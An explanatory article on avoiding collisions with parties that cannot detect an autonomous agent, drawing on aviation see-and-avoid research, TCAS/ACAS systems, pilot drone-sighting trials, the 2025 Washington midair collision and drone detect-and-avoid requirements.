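# Safe operation of autonomous agents that others cannot detect

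## The problem: avoiding others who cannot see you

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions. Many agents, such as small drones, delivery robots and software agents on websites, share spaces with people, vehicles and other programs. Most rules for sharing a space rely on mutual avoidance, in which both parties can notice a conflict and act on it. Drivers, walkers, sailors and pilots all depend on it. Mutual avoidance fails when others cannot notice the agent, or notice it too late to act. The people who build and run the agent then need another way to prevent conflicts.

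People in aviation have thought about this problem longer than people in most fields, and their terms carry over well. Pilots call mutual avoidance "see-and-avoid", meaning that each pilot looks out for other aircraft and steers clear of them.

When two light aircraft converge on a clear day, each pilot must complete a series of steps to avoid a collision. Hobbs (1991) lists them in *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, a study for Australia's air accident investigators. Pilots must look outside the cockpit, search the view, and notice an object, most likely at the edge of vision. They must then look straight at the object to identify it as an aircraft, judge whether it is a threat, choose an escape, move the controls, and wait for their own aircraft to respond. If any step fails, the whole attempt fails.

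When two aircraft are on a collision course, each pilot has a chance to see and avoid the other, and often only one needs to succeed. Hobbs reprinted an account from a pilot near Parafield, in South Australia, who met another aircraft at the same height on a collision course. The pilot waggled the wings, switched on the landing light, descended 200 feet and watched the other aircraft pass overhead. Its pilot gave no sign of having noticed. This is one-sided avoidance, in which only one party notices the conflict, so only that party can act.

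Two pilots who can see each other are safer than two where only one can see the other, because one may notice what the other misses. Suppose each pilot misses the other in one encounter out of three, and the two failures are independent. Both then miss in one encounter out of nine. If one pilot cannot see the other, neither sees the other in one encounter out of three. Real failures are not fully independent, since haze hampers both pilots at once, so the true benefit of having both pilots able to see each other is smaller.

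### Who can detect whom

Here, a party is detectable if the other can notice it early enough to act. An agent and any other party can each be detectable or undetectable to the other, which gives four possibilities.

| Who can detect the other | What can still keep them apart |
|---|---|
| Both | Mutual avoidance, with rules on who yields |
| Only the agent | The agent does all the avoiding, or emits a signal that makes it detectable |
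| Only the other party | The other party does all the avoiding, and the agent moves predictably |
| Neither | Advance planning, or a third party who can detect both |

In every row, designers can also plan the conflict away beforehand or make a collision less damaging.

When an agent can detect another party that cannot detect it, the agent has to assume that the other party will not react to it. Crewed aircraft face this problem too. Hobbs gives the example of a jet at 250 knots and a light aircraft at 100 knots on converging paths. The light aircraft always appears fairly near the centre of the jet's windscreen, but the jet can approach from any angle, including from parts of the sky that the light aircraft's pilot cannot see.

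Garmin's Autoland, which takes over and lands an aircraft if the pilot collapses, is an example of the reverse because it cannot see and avoid anything. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), an aircraft under Autoland's control counts as being in distress and has priority over all others. Autoland announces itself by radio, and pilots who hear the message should give way. Without that message, a pilot who had not seen the aircraft would have no reason to move.

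Equipment can shift an encounter from one row to another. An FAA booklet describes how this works for TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that US rules require on larger airliners. TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio and tracks the automatic replies from their transponders. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If the second aircraft has only a transponder that reports altitude, only the first pilot gets an instruction. If the transponder does not report altitude, the first pilot gets a warning to look for traffic but no escape instruction. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

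### Presence, identity and intention

An agent can hide from others that it is there, what it is, and what it will do next. A signal may reveal one of these and leave the rest hidden.

Ships deal with all three. Under the collision rules reprinted in *Navigation Rules* (2022) by NOAA, the US ocean agency, a vessel's lights reveal its presence at night. Their colours and arrangement indicate which way it is heading and whether it is, for instance, towing, trawling or under sail. In a narrow channel, a vessel that can overtake only if the other makes room must first signal its intention by whistle, and the other whistles back if it agrees. A vessel can also show its intention by how it moves. When it turns to avoid another, it should, if circumstances allow, turn far enough for the other to notice, and it should avoid a series of small changes.

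An agent may also broadcast something false about itself. In *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, Sweeney and Ali (2025) describe an emergency near Denver in December 2025, when the cabin of a twin-engine aircraft lost pressure. Autoland engaged and radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated and where the aircraft was going. The destination was correct, but both pilots were conscious, wearing oxygen masks, and had decided to leave the system running. The mistake did no harm because the controllers mainly needed to know where the aircraft would land. Identity matters more in other cases, such as AI agents that websites register as visitors but cannot tell from people.

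Evasive action can fail even when both parties know the other is there, because neither knows what the other will do. Hobbs describes two aircraft meeting head-on with wings level, so the area in which they can touch is fairly small. If both pilots bank just before impact, so that their wings are at right angles to each other, that area grows and a collision becomes more likely. TCAS has a similar weakness, since its advice depends on the other aircraft not making a move that cancels it out. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but also causes a few.

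### The time budget

Whether someone can notice an agent "early enough" is a matter of arithmetic:

time budget = distance at detection ÷ closing speed

Closing speed is the rate at which the gap between the two shrinks. A party can avoid the collision only if its time budget is longer than its reaction time. For pilots, the FAA's guidance uses a figure of 12.5 seconds, from US naval safety data:

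| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 |

Judging and deciding take nine of the 12.5 seconds. The total excludes time spent searching the sky beforehand, and Hobbs expects older or less experienced pilots to need longer.

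Two light aircraft that meet head-on at 100 knots each close at 200 knots, covering about 0.7 nautical miles (1.3 kilometres) in 12.5 seconds. A pilot who first sees the other aircraft any closer than that has probably seen it too late. If a pilot can make out a small hovering object from half a nautical mile, an aircraft flying at 100 knots will reach it in 18 seconds, which is enough time to avoid it, but one flying at 200 knots will reach it in nine, which is too little. Whether an object counts as detectable therefore depends on the speed of the approaching aircraft as well as on the object itself.

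A computer may judge a situation and decide what to do much faster than a pilot. This helps the agent avoid others but gives them no more time to avoid it.

TCAS uses the same formula. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it warns the pilot when the aircraft are about 40 seconds from their closest point and gives an escape instruction at about 25 seconds, if they are also close or converging in height. The formula works badly when aircraft close slowly. By the formula, two aircraft 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) apart and closing at 20 knots are 36 seconds from meeting, which is too long to trigger an instruction, but a slight turn by either could bring them together almost at once. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 0.55 nautical miles in that height band, within which the system can issue an instruction however slowly the aircraft are closing. An agent that works near people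 at low speed needs a similar minimum distance.

### Prevention, avoidance and harm limitation

There are three broad ways to deal with a possible collision. Prevention means planning ahead so that the two paths cannot conflict. Avoidance means noticing a conflict as it develops and acting to escape it. Harm limitation means designing the agent so that a collision does less damage, for example by making it lighter or softer. Prevention and harm limitation can both work when neither party notices the other. Harm limitation is also the only protection left when the other two fail, as when a weather balloon struck an airliner in 2025.

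The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, arranges the first two in layers. The first layer is planning: organising the airspace, matching traffic to capacity and putting flights in sequence. The second is separation, which keeps each aircraft at least a set minimum distance from every hazard during the flight. Whoever is responsible for separation predicts the aircraft's path, looks for conflicts along it, works out a change and checks that the change has worked. The third layer, collision avoidance, begins when separation has failed. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (Weinert, 2019) also places drones' automatic avoidance systems in this third layer.

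Separation means avoiding a hazard early and by a wide margin, and it does not require two aircraft to detect each other. A controller who can track both can keep them apart in thick cloud. ICAO insists that everyone know in advance who is responsible for separation from each hazard. The pilot may be responsible for weather and terrain, and a controller for other traffic.

ICAO also says that separation, the second layer, must reach its required level of safety as if collision avoidance, the last layer, did not exist. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) mentions a contrary argument, that airlines could recover the cost of avoidance equipment if regulators let aircraft fly closer together. ICAO rejects this argument because collision avoidance is meant for when separation fails. For the same reason, ICAO wants collision avoidance to be independent of the equipment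 that separation uses.

TCAS only partly meets that last condition. It needs no help from the ground, but it depends on the same transponders as controllers' radar, so a transponder failure weakens both layers.

### Why crowding makes it worse

Among N parties in the same space, the number of pairs that could conflict is

N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

N aircraft can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each aircraft can meet N − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Two aircraft make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. Hobbs used the formula to argue that the risk of collision grows faster than traffic. Actual collisions had not risen as steeply, which Hobbs attributed to air traffic control, flight rules and pilots keeping a lookout.

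The formula also gives a rough measure of what prevention can achieve. Ten aircraft in one block of airspace make 45 pairs. Planners can reduce this to 20, without anyone having to see another aircraft, by putting five in one block and five in another with no crossing between them.

Adding undetectable agents changes the number of pairs and also the proportion in which both parties, one or neither can act to avoid a collision. For example, the ten might be seven crewed aircraft, whose pilots can all see one another, and three drones, which can detect the crewed aircraft but can't be detected by them or by each other. Both parties can then act in 21 of the 45 pairs, only the drone can act in another 21, and neither can act in the remaining three. Doubling the drones to six raises the number of pairs in which neither can act from three to 15.

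### Right of way

A right-of-way rule determines which of two parties must yield. *Right-of-way rules*, the US rule for aircraft in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), first requires everyone operating an aircraft to be vigilant, whenever the weather allows, so as to see and avoid others. When two aircraft of the same category converge, it gives priority to the one on the other's right. Balloons have priority over every other category, and gliders have priority over powered aircraft. Two aircraft that meet head-on must both turn right.

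These rules work only if the pilot who must give way can detect the other aircraft. The overtaking rule fits this condition well, because the pilot behind must keep clear and also has the better view. The ranking by category fits it less well, because it gives priority to aircraft that have trouble getting out of the way, and some of those are also hard to see.

At sea, the vessel with priority must hold its course and speed so that the other vessel can plan around it. If the other vessel has not detected it, holding steady carries it towards a collision. The rules allow the vessel with priority to manoeuvre once the other is clearly not taking proper action, and require it to do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. But this only works if someone aboard notices the danger in time.

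These priorities apply only to vessels "in sight of one another", which the rules define as one being visible from the other, on the assumption that sight works both ways. In fog, when vessels cannot see each other, the rules no longer require one vessel to yield and the other to hold its course. Every vessel must keep to a safe speed, and power-driven vessels must have their engines ready to manoeuvre. A crew that hears a fog signal ahead must generally slow to the minimum speed at which the vessel can still steer. A crew that detects another vessel by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if there is a risk of collision.

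Under the eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone in the United States must yield to all other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of them unless well clear. Pilots therefore don't have to give way to a drone they may never see, but the rule protects them only if the drone or its operator can detect their aircraft in time.

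## How often pilots see small drones

Several research teams have flown small drones near pilots and counted how often the pilots noticed them. In the trials with quadcopters (drones with four rotors), pilots saw the drone in fewer than 40% of encounters, even though they knew one might be there. Pilots often miss full-sized aircraft too, so much of the explanation is not specific to drones.

### Why pilots miss other aircraft

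An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves in the pilot's view. Suppose two aircraft fly straight, at steady speeds, towards a point that they will reach together. Their distances from that point shrink in proportion, so the triangle between the two aircraft and the point gets smaller but keeps its shape, and each pilot still sees the other aircraft in the same direction. As Hobbs explains, it stays at one spot on the windscreen and only grows. Human eyes notice movement much better than they notice still objects, so pilots may find the most dangerous aircraft in view among the hardest to notice.

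An oncoming aircraft's apparent size doubles only when the distance halves, so most of the growth comes just before impact. Hobbs gives the example of a light aircraft and a military jet closing at 600 knots. Three seconds before impact, the oncoming aircraft spans half a degree, about the width of the full moon. It reaches one degree at 1.5 seconds and two degrees at 0.75 seconds.

Pilots cannot search the whole sky quickly enough to make up for this. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and five degrees away from it their vision is a quarter as sharp. Pilots therefore search by moving their eyes in jumps, and take in the view only during the pauses. The FAA recommends jumps of ten degrees or less and allows about a second for each pause. At ten degrees per jump, an area 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high needs 18 × 3 = 54 pauses, or about 54 seconds. In that time an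 aircraft closing at 200 knots comes three nautical miles nearer. Hobbs also cites a calculation in which a scan takes 2,700 pauses and about 15 minutes. Pilots also have other work to do. In one American study, private pilots spent about half their time looking outside, and an estimate from the late 1960s put the figure for airline pilots at a fifth.

The cockpit blocks part of a pilot's view. After two light aircraft on training and test flights collided near Mangalore, Australia, in February 2020, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what each pilot could have seen. Its *Aircraft performance and cockpit visibility study* found that the aircraft's structure probably hid the other aircraft from two of the four pilots at key moments. Cloud made a sighting unlikely that day, but the ATSB concluded that closing speed and blocked views would have limited the chances even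 in clear air. It advises pilots to move their whole head while scanning, because a converging aircraft can stay hidden behind the same window post until impact if the pilot sits still.

Bright flashing lights (strobes) do little to make aircraft easier to see against a daytime sky. Hobbs reports a calculation that a strobe needs an intensity of about 5,000 candelas to be visible from three nautical miles on a very dark day, and more than 100,000 in full daylight. Most aircraft strobes at the time produced between 100 and 400. Field trials were consistent with the calculation. In US Air Force tests in 1976, observers always saw the aircraft before they saw its strobe. In a US Army trial in 1970, strobes did not help observers on a hilltop spot approaching helicopters against a daytime sky, but they did help when the helicopter appeared against the ground.

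### How often lookout works between crewed aircraft

Hobbs thought the most damning evidence came from flight trials by John Andrews in the United States. In one trial, 24 pilots flew a single-engine Beech Bonanza cross-country and had to call out any traffic they saw. They thought the study was about workload and didn't know that a twin-engine Cessna would approach them several times on near-collision courses, always while the Bonanza was cruising and its pilot had little to do. The pilots saw the Cessna in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56%.

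Andrews also found that a traffic alert made a pilot's search about eight times as effective, because the pilot then knew where to look. This may mean that one second of searching after an alert is as effective as about eight seconds without one. It cannot mean that alerted pilots made eight times as many sightings, since the sighting rate without alerts was already 56%.

Graham and Orr, in a 1970 analysis that Hobbs also cites, estimated that see-and-avoid prevents 97% of possible collisions at closing speeds of 101 to 199 knots, but only 47% above 400 knots. The 97% seems hard to reconcile with Andrews's 56%, which measures aircraft seen rather than collisions prevented. Part of the difference may be that Andrews tested only one of the two pilots. If each pilot independently had a 56% chance of seeing the other aircraft, at least one would see the other in about 81% of encounters. The 97%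 is also an estimate, whereas Andrews counted real sightings.

### The Washington collision

An alert helps only if the pilot finds the right aircraft. On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flying along the Potomac River collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the last two minutes before the collision in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", which makes the pilot responsible for staying clear of the other aircraft. The controller agreed. But several aircraft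 were approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

Bramble (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explained to the board why the Army crew probably looked in the wrong place. The jet was circling to a runway that only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals used, and radio static had cut out the word "circling". The instructor probably confused the jet with one of the aircraft lined up for the main runway. Night-vision goggles also narrowed the crew's view, and the jet appeared to move little against the city lights.

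About 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, without giving its direction or distance. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight. The jet's crew, busy with the turn towards the runway, saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. The controller had never told them about the helicopter. Their TCAS had warned of traffic, but it gives no escape instructions that close to the ground.

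The NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failing to act on evidence of the danger. It also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", which kept traffic moving without regard for the limits of see-and-avoid. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, an overloaded control tower, and altimeter errors that left the helicopter above its permitted height. The NTSB found that the Army had not adequately explained these errors to its pilots. The Army's own investigation cited missed radio transmissions, altitude discrepancies and gaps in military safety oversight, according to *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* (Ryan, 2026).

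ICAO treats separation as the second layer of protection. Controllers at Washington relied on pilots' eyes for it, although lookout is reliable enough only for the last layer. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told a congressional committee that controllers had come to expect visual separation to work because it so often had, which made it harder to notice when it was failing.

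After the accident, in March 2025, the FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route from its charts and barred the use of the jet's runway during certain helicopter flights. The NTSB simulated the accident with a newer avoidance system, ACAS Xa, set to give escape instructions at lower heights than TCAS does. This cut the simulated risk of collision by more than 90%.

### Trials with drones

The same limits apply to a small drone, which is also harder to see because of its size. Hobbs mentions a suggestion by US investigators that a pilot can identify an aircraft once it spans 12 minutes of arc, or a fifth of a degree. A light aircraft with a 36-foot wingspan reaches that size at about 10,300 feet, which leaves the pilot 61 seconds at a closing speed of 100 knots. A quadcopter 14 inches across reaches it at about 330 feet, which leaves two seconds. Pilots in the trials saw quadcopters from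 farther away than this, so the threshold is only a rough guide. The light aircraft would still reach any such threshold about 31 times farther away than the quadcopter.

Researchers at Oklahoma State University and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University ran most of the flight trials. *Tower Controllers’ Visual Detection of a Small Unmanned Aircraft System* (Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues, 2019) summarises the early ones. In 2016, pilots flying in daylight saw a quadcopter in about 37% of encounters, typically from about 500 feet. They saw a fixed-wing drone with a 6.75-foot wingspan from farther away, about half a mile on average. They also tended to overestimate how far away the quadcopter was, and therefore how much time they had.

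In a daytime trial in 2019, ten pilots flew landing approaches towards a quadcopter hovering or moving 50 feet above the ground. They saw it in 12 of 40 encounters. They saw it in 9 of the 18 encounters where it was moving, at an average distance of 1,593 feet, but in 3 of the 22 where it hovered, at an average of 647 feet.

The lower figure is probably more relevant to real collisions. A drone that drifts across the windscreen is easier to see, but the drift means it is probably not on a collision course. A drone hovering in the aircraft's path stays at one spot in the pilot's view, as a converging aircraft does. But three sightings are too few for a precise rate, and a later night trial found no difference between hovering and moving drones.

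Loffi, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Pilot Visual Detection of Small Unmanned Aircraft on Final Approach*, recruited ten pilots under 30 to fly a Cessna 172 towards a runway in Oklahoma. Each pilot made five approaches. On four of them, a white quadcopter with a strobe on top flew about 1,000 feet short of the runway. It hovered to the left on one approach and to the right on another, and crossed at an angle on the other two, once from each side. On the fifth there was no drone, to check for false sightings. A safety pilot sat beside each participant, and the drone's crew moved it aside when necessary.

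The pilots again saw the drone in 12 of 40 encounters, six times while it hovered and six times while it moved. They saw it in nine of 20 passes on the right, where the ground was dark, but in three of 20 on the left, among the airport's lights. Three pilots commented that they had at first mistaken the strobe for airport lighting. Another pilot reported two drones but later decided they had probably been porch lights, so the researchers excluded those sightings.

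Many of the 12 sightings came too late. In four, the aircraft had already passed the drone. Loffi and colleagues counted six sightings, or 15% of all encounters, that left at least 12.5 seconds to react, but only five of the individual times they list are that long.

Strobes were no more effective on drones in daylight than on larger aircraft. In *Pilot Visual Detection of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Wallace, Loffi and colleagues (2018) sent ten pilots towards a strobe-lit quadcopter in bright afternoon sun. The pilots saw it in three of 39 encounters (7.7%), too few for the researchers to tell whether the strobe had made any difference.

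All these samples are small and come from one group of researchers. The pilots also knew they were looking for drones, so ordinary pilots would probably see fewer. The difference from Andrews's trial is therefore larger than the percentages show, because Andrews's pilots saw a full-sized aircraft in 56% of encounters without knowing that anyone was testing their lookout.

### How much time a sighting leaves

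The third chapter of Hobbs's report uses the FAA's reaction time of 12.5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 169 feet per second, so its pilot must see the drone from at least 2,110 feet away to have time to react. This distance assumes that the drone's own speed adds nothing to the closing speed.

| Drone and conditions | Average sighting distance (feet) | Time budget at 100 knots (seconds) |
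|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, cruising flight, day | About 500 | 3 |
| Hovering quadcopter, approach, day | 647 | 3.8 |
| Moving quadcopter, approach, day | 1,593 | 9.4 |
| Hovering quadcopter with strobe, approach, night | 1,706 | 10.1 |
| Moving quadcopter with strobe, approach, night | 2,556 | 15.1 |
| Fixed-wing drone, cruising flight, day | About 2,600 | 15 |

None of the daytime averages for quadcopters leaves enough time. The night averages overstate the time available because they include the four sightings made after the aircraft had passed the drone. Every average in the table also excludes the encounters in which the pilot never saw the drone and so had no time to react. These were 70% of encounters in the approach trials.

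### Can a controller see the drone instead?

A third party who can see both aircraft could warn the pilot. Lennertz and colleagues tested this with nine air traffic controllers, who averaged 27 years' experience in control towers. The controllers stood beside the runway at a small airport in Massachusetts and directed a light aircraft through eight circuits. On six circuits, a quadcopter hovered nearby at 175 or 300 feet. One circuit had no drone and the last had two, so each controller had eight chances to see a drone.

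The controllers detected a drone in 19 of 72 chances (26%), and nobody saw both drones on the last circuit. They overestimated the drone's height by an average of 632 feet. They got its position roughly right in only four of the 19 cases. In 11 others, they put the drone on the wrong side of the aircraft, or ahead of it when it was beside or behind. They were generally confident in these reports.

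A pilot who trusted such a warning would search the wrong part of the sky and lose the main benefit of an alert. The controllers might have done better from the height of a real tower, but they would also have had more aircraft to handle there.

### Lookout as a last resort

Hobbs considers unwarned lookout unsuitable as the main way of separating airliners, but sees a limited place for it as a last resort at low closing speeds. Graham and Orr's 97% figure supports that view. Hobbs also cites an estimate that, with neither air traffic services nor any ability to see and avoid, mid-air collisions would be 34 times as frequent en route and 80 times as frequent around airports. That estimate does not separate the effect of lookout from that of controllers.

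Australia's aviation regulator defended lookout more strongly. Hobbs had recommended that airliners never depend on unwarned lookout alone. In replies printed with later copies of Hobbs's report, the regulator objected to the word "never". It said in 1998 that human error or equipment failure can always leave pilots with only unwarned lookout, however many other systems they have. In 2001 it added that the recommendation would require controlled airspace wherever airlines fly, at a cost out of proportion to the risk. It also worried that too much criticism of lookout might lead pilots to scan less and depend too heavily on radio alerts.

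Pilots have good reason to keep looking outside, since a glance takes little effort and needs no equipment in the other aircraft. Flying slowly helps them see other aircraft, but it helps much less when the other aircraft is a small drone. Lennertz and colleagues cite a model by Woo (2017) that accounts for the drone's size, the speeds of both aircraft and the pilot's reaction time. For a drone with an area of one square foot, seen in good contrast, the model predicts that a pilot flying at 60 knots will detect it about 9.5% of the time. Above 140 knots, the predicted rate is below 1%.

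Pilots therefore cannot reliably give way to small drones by sight, although a US proposal would require some pilots to do so. Avoiding a collision depends mostly on the drone's sensors or on its operator watching for aircraft.

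## How a drone avoids aircraft that cannot see it

An operator who keeps a drone in sight can also watch the sky around it and steer it clear of approaching aircraft. On deliveries and long survey flights, the drone leaves the operator's view, so equipment called a detect-and-avoid system has to watch for other aircraft. US rules require small drones to stay within the operator's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants an exception. Operators who apply for one must explain how they will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

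### Five steps to avoid a collision

The system must first sense the aircraft, by receiving its radio broadcast or detecting it with a camera, microphone or radar. A single detection gives a position, often a rough one.

Second, the drone links successive detections into a track, which shows the aircraft's speed and direction. Errors in the detected positions cause errors in the estimated speed. Some systems therefore keep a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a probability, instead of a single best guess.

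From the track, the system predicts the closest approach, the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest each other if neither turns. If r is the aircraft's position relative to the drone, and v is its velocity relative to the drone, then

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

miss distance = |r + v × time to closest approach|

Suppose an aircraft is 6,000 feet ahead of the drone and 300 feet to its right, and the forward distance between them shrinks by 250 feet per second. The closest approach will be in 24 seconds, when the aircraft passes 300 feet to the drone's right.

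This prediction assumes that the aircraft flies straight at a steady speed. The assumption is reasonable for a pilot who hasn't noticed the drone, but less reliable near the ground. Patrol helicopters and hobbyists' powered paragliders turn more often than aircraft cruising at altitude, as Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, a study from Amazon's drone delivery business.

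Fourth, the system chooses whether to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Changing speed is the least effective choice, because a drone that slows down in front of an oncoming aircraft delays the collision but stays in the way. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, simulated a hovering rotorcraft in the path of an aeroplane that had no avoidance system. Speed changes failed to prevent 20.9% of near collisions, compared with 17.2% for horizontal manoeuvres and 2.8% for climbing or descending.

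Finally, the system checks whether the manoeuvre is working, and brings the drone back to its route once the aircraft has passed. Industry standards cover the escape but not the return, according to Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*. They simulated four aircraft crossing a space about 20 kilometres wide, all at the same height and all using the same avoidance system for small drones. Repeated escapes and returns raised fuel use by 20.7%. In 4.1% of the scenarios, two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. All four could avoid one another, so the result is more about crowding than one-sided avoidance, but a lone drone can also put itself in danger again by turning back.

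### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

That simulation used ACAS sXu, which belongs to the same family as ACAS Xa, the airliner system that the NTSB tested in its simulation of the Washington collision. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the family works.

The older TCAS follows rules to project a standard climb and a standard descent, pick the direction that gives more separation, and then find the gentlest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Engineers found these rules hard to adapt because changing one could affect the others in ways that were difficult to predict.

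ACAS X uses a table of costs instead. Its designers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing an instruction or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision. For each situation one step earlier, it calculates what each manoeuvre would probably lead to:

cost of a manoeuvre = immediate penalty + average cost of the best choices afterwards

The algorithm stores the results for one time step and repeats the calculation for the step before it, until the table covers every situation. In flight, the system looks up each manoeuvre's penalties for the positions the other aircraft might be in, weights them by the probability of each position and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

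Doing nothing sometimes carries the lowest penalty. If the two aircraft are almost level and still some way apart, waiting may show whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The table also gives no instruction when a collision is so close that no manoeuvre can prevent it, because an instruction would only add a penalty.

ACAS sXu is for drones of up to 55 pounds. Many of these climb and descend slowly, so the system uses gentler vertical manoeuvres than the airliner version and adds turns. RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, has published a standard for it, but FAA officials told GAO that work to adapt the technology for flights beyond the operator's sight was still at an early stage.

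### What each sensor can detect

A drone must detect an aircraft before it can choose a manoeuvre to avoid it. The most common sensor is an ADS-B receiver. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and velocity at least once a second. Receiving these broadcasts, either on the drone or on the ground, is called ADS-B In. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft from a few miles away. In the United States, small drones are generally not allowed to broadcast on ADS-B themselves.

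The other sensors do not need the aircraft to broadcast anything.

| Sensor | What it can detect | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Aircraft that broadcast, often from miles away | Silent aircraft; hills that block the signal; GPS jamming or false GPS signals |
| Camera | Any aircraft in clear view | Cloud and darkness; birds that look like aircraft |
| Microphone | Engines and propellers, best in quiet, remote places | Wind and road noise |
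| Ground radar | Aircraft that reflect its signal, by day or night | Short range; hard to move, so the drone must stay in one area |

Most of this comparison comes from GAO's interviews with about two dozen companies, associations and agencies, some of which sell or use the equipment. It is a fair guide to each sensor's weaknesses, but it does not show how often each one misses an aircraft.

More than one detection method can miss the same aircraft. A glider without an electrical system cannot power ordinary ADS-B equipment, and it has no engine noise for a microphone to pick up. Only a camera or radar is likely to detect it.

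A camera measures direction accurately but distance poorly, whereas Doppler radar usually measures distance and speed well and direction less well. Each sensor's errors affect which way the drone should move.

### Two protected zones

US rules require drone operators to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but don't specify a distance. Standards for small drones defined "well clear" as being at least either 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet away vertically. A drone can therefore pass directly under an aircraft if it stays at least 250 feet below.

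A smaller zone inside this one defines a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers based the smaller zone on the typical size of crewed aircraft. It lets them count dangerous encounters in a simulation without modelling each aircraft's exact shape. A 2025 review by Katz and colleagues cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision.

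The larger zone protects the other pilot's right of way. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* that a pilot with priority should not have to manoeuvre at all. If an emergency escape becomes necessary, the drone has already failed to yield, even if nobody is hurt.

### How far away the drone must detect an aircraft

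The well-clear zone determines how much warning a drone needs. For a drone that escapes by climbing or descending,

detection distance = 2,000 feet + closing speed × (delay + 250 feet ÷ vertical speed)

Suppose a drone is flying at 30 knots towards an aircraft that is approaching head-on at 120 knots and at the same height. They close at 150 knots, or about 253 feet per second. If the drone descends at 10 feet per second, it needs 25 seconds to descend 250 feet. If the system takes another five seconds to confirm the track, choose a manoeuvre and start moving, the gap shrinks by about 7,600 feet over the full 30 seconds. To be 250 feet below the aircraft before it comes within 2,000 feet, the drone must detect it from about 9,600 feet, or 1.6 nautical miles.

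| Case | Detection distance needed (feet) |
|---|---|
| Example above | 9,600 |
| Drone descends at 20 feet per second | 6,400 |
| Aircraft flies at 60 knots | 6,600 |
| Drone avoids only the near mid-air collision zone | 4,300 |

The last row assumes that the drone descends 100 feet before the aircraft is 500 feet away.

The calculation also assumes that the drone has room to descend. A drone flying at 200 feet would have to climb or turn instead. Turning takes longer, since a drone moving sideways at 30 knots needs about 40 seconds to cover 2,000 feet.

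ADS-B In can provide 9,600 feet of warning if the aircraft broadcasts its position. For aircraft that do not, Callari and colleagues expect reliable detection only within a kilometre, about 3,300 feet. In the example, the aircraft would cover that distance in 13 seconds. After the five-second delay, the drone would have time to descend only 80 feet before the aircraft passed overhead. The two would miss each other, but the encounter would still count as a near mid-air collision.

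Another drawback of microphones is that sound takes about eight and a half seconds to travel 9,600 feet. In that time, an aircraft flying towards the microphone at 120 knots gets about 1,700 feet closer.

### The risk ratio and the ASTM limits

A single example cannot show how well a system works across all the encounters it may face. Engineers use the risk ratio for this:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

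A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.30 means that three near collisions happen with the system for every ten that would happen without it. The count with the system includes near collisions that it fails to prevent and any that it causes by moving the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it.

Developers calculate the ratio by simulating thousands of encounters twice, once with the system and once without. The *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), from the international standards organisation ASTM, calls for real flights first, to check that the simulated sensors and manoeuvres match the real ones.

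ASTM's limits for small drones depend on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position. The drone's risk ratio must be at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast and 0.30 against those that do not. The second limit is looser because an aircraft that does not broadcast is harder to detect in time. For these aircraft, ASTM also limits the loss-of-well-clear ratio to 0.50.

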